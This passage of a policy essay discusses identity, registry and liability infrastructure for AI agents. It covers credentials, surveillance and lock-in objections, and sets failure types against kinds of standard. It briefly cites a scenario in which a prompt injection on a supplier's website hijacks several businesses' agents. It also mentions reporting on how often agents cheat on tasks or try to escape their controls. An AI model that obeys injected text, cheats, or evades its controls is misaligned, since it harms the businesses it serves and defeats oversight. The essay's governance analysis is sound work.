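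Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web*, want agents to carry non-transferable identity tokens so that an agent can't shed its debts and bad reputation. They compare agents to ships, which maritime law can hold liable when the owners are distant or unknown. But an owner can't quickly replace a ship that a port has seized, while an operator can copy an agent's software, start it under a new identifier and leave the old token behind. As with any name that is easy to replace, the tokens would deter this only if counterparties treated newcomers worse.

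Europeans disagree about whether AI agents need their own identity infrastructure. The EU is introducing digital identity wallets, and McConvey (2026), in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce*, reports that the FIDO Alliance and the project WE BUILD see them as a foundation for agents. *AI agents cannot be governed without their own digital identity* (2026), from the think tank CEPS, argues that the EU should build dedicated infrastructure. The choice matters less than whether an institution that bears real risk accepts the resulting credentials. In the United States, the Treasury's financial-crime agency, FinCEN, recently decided that banks may use verifiable credentials to check customers in some circumstances, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (2026). Decisions like this give companies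 a reason to obtain credentials and issuers a reason to check applicants properly.

### What companies will build without being told to

Alan Chan, who led the work on *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, expects private companies to build most of what agents need. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Chan argues that developers will build what customers will pay for. That includes spending limits, previews and undo functions to control agents, and protocols that let agents deal with websites and with one another. But hardly anybody chooses an agent because it adds less to systemic risk, so companies have little reason to invest in reducing that risk.

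Events in 2026 mostly fit this account. Payment mandates, agent logins and x402 all help someone complete a transaction, but no one has built a way to halt agents across platforms.

In Chan's example of a systemic failure, a single prompt injection on a supplier's website hijacks the stock-keeping agents of several businesses. A shared monitoring system that pooled anonymised reports might detect the pattern, but each business would prefer that others pay for it.

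Suppose 200 marketplaces could each join such a system for $10,000 a year, and each one that joins reduces every marketplace's expected losses by $100 a year. If everyone joins, each marketplace pays $10,000 and saves $20,000. But a marketplace's own decision to join saves it only $100, whatever the others do, so none of them joins. Competition further discourages joining, because the reports might reveal a marketplace's problems to its rivals.

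Financial regulators solved similar problems only after crises. As Chan notes, the United States standardised its circuit breakers after the 1987 stock market crash and created a council to watch for risks across the financial system after the 2008 crisis.

Chan finds that the only thing governments clearly have to supply is a way to verify official IDs. If a firm's agent presents a government-issued company credential to a supplier, the supplier needs the government's public key to check it. For systemic risks, Chan thinks governments should monitor how agents spread through the economy and critical infrastructure, and step in if private efforts fail. Governments may lack the skills to build such systems, and users may avoid government systems for fear of surveillance.

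Waiting risks the kind of delay that held up the LEI. However, some preparations cost very little even if they prove unnecessary, and Chan agrees that convening companies could be worthwhile in any case. A government could, without building anything, bring marketplaces, registries and model developers together and settle who may order a halt and who is liable for the interruption.

Reid and colleagues point out that a commercial platform can give identity credentials to its own agents but gains nothing by issuing them to agents it doesn't control. Agents that people host themselves therefore have no obvious issuer. Websites had a similar gap until Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates.

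The Let's Encrypt precedent covers only the easier half of the problem, because it checks automatically whether an applicant controls a web address, but not who the applicant is. A free issuer could do the same for agents, which would show a supplier that today's purchasing agent is tied to the same web address as last month's. It costs more to show that a particular company accepts liability for the agent, because someone must check a business register and confirm that a person has the right to represent the company. Governments already run the registers, so they could lower that cost by issuing signed company records. Reid and colleagues suggest a standards body with government funding for the wider task, and say that none has taken it on.

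### Objections to agent identity

A registry would create a surveillance risk, because it would record who owns each agent and every query would reveal who was about to trade with whom. Escrow helps by keeping names separate from queries. The registry could also give a firm a signed credential that lasts an hour, which the firm's purchasing agent shows to suppliers. The registry's records would then show that the agent was active but not whom it dealt with, though a withdrawn permission might work for up to another hour. No technical design can make up for a government that demands names without a court order. Hadfield and colleagues also note that people who don't use agents may have to prove that they aren't agents themselves.

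**Criminals will opt out**, but they will be more conspicuous as honest users register. In the earlier example, a bank receives 9,900 logins in a month from customers' agents and 100 from thieves' programs. If a tenth of the honest agents carry credentials, thieves' share of the logins without credentials rises only from 1% to 1.1%. If nine-tenths do, 990 honest logins and 100 from thieves remain without credentials, and the thieves' share is about 9%. The bank can then examine that smaller group closely. Some criminals will steal or rent an identity, which takes more money or effort than having none.

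**Small operators and self-hosted agents lose out.** On the same figures, a bank that blocks every agent without a credential turns away about ten honest ones for each thief. Many of those would probably be agents that people run on their own machines, or that belong to businesses too small to bother with registration. Asking for identity only when the stakes are high would spare most of them, as would a free issuer that registers self-hosted agents. The bill of materials could also put small developers at a disadvantage, because they may not be able to afford the evaluations that large ones list, and suppliers may come to treat missing evaluations as a warning.

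**Vendor lock-in.** Chan warns that an identification scheme might work only for one platform's agents, much as a business can't move its profile from Google Maps to Yelp. Infrastructure owners might also give their preferred agents faster service. Chan had seen no evidence of either, but Amazon now helps lead the FIDO login group while blocking a rival's assistant from its shop. Amazon may have good security reasons, and the group's work is open to any FIDO member, but outsiders can't easily tell a security measure from a competitive one. Estonia's RIA similarly warns that a country's public services could become dependent on foreign proprietary systems. Open specifications reduce this risk only if agents can also move their identities and records between providers.

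A registry that every supplier relies on is a single point of failure. If it works 99.9% of the time, it is down for almost nine hours a year, and all large orders between agents must wait until it is back. Ten registries would spread that risk, but a supplier that accepts all ten is exposed to a break-in at the weakest. If attackers have a 1% chance of breaking into each registry in a year, they have almost a 10% chance of breaking into at least one, and could then issue themselves an identity in any firm's name.

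In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and created false certificates for Google and other sites. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company soon went bankrupt. The response worked because a handful of browser makers decide which issuers' certificates most people's computers accept. Suppliers that deal with agents have no such group, so a network of agent registries would need one before its first break-in.

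**An agent's identity doesn't show how it will behave.** The ITU's terms of reference make the same point and treat trust as a judgement that a counterparty must keep re-evaluating. A registry can still make behaviour easier to judge by giving people a place to record what they learn. Hadfield and colleagues propose that AI companies regularly publish "model deployment cards" on how their models behave after release, including how often agents cheat on tasks or try to escape their controls. A supplier could look up the model named in the purchasing agent's bill of materials and decide whether to ask for payment in advance, though it would have to take the firm's word about which model the agent uses.

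The bill of materials may matter more for systemic risk than the identifier. A registry could publish how many agents run on each model without naming their owners. Regulators could then see that, say, 60% of purchasing agents depended on one developer, much as the LEI helped them find exposures that many banks shared. If someone discovered a serious flaw in a model, the registry could warn all its users the same day. This would work only for registered agents, but large companies with many agents have the least reason to stay out, and their failures would do the most damage.

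### What each kind of standard would change

| Failure | Identity standards | Governance standards | Economic standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Expose impostors, and link one party's many names if issuers check for duplicates. Do little about hijacked agents. | Let marketplaces share bans and suspend dishonest sellers, with a way to correct false reports. | Make cheating less profitable through deposits, and return some money through delayed clearance and refunds. |
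| Excess commitments | Let a supplier check an agent's current limit before accepting an order. | Set an agreed signal for withdrawing permission, shared definitions of terms and a place to settle disputes. | Cap the size of the mistake and decide who pays to cancel or return an order. |
| Untraceable harm | Lead a victim from an agent to a responsible legal person, if the operator has registered. | Require operators to disclose incidents, and set rules for unmasking an owner. | Pay victims through compulsory insurance when the operator is known but can't pay. |
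| Spreading errors | Speed up tracing and warnings. Don't prevent the first error, or a flaw that many agents share. | Pool reports to detect the pattern, and allow a halt across platforms. | Keep the combined loss small through spending caps. Insurance without caps may concentrate it. |
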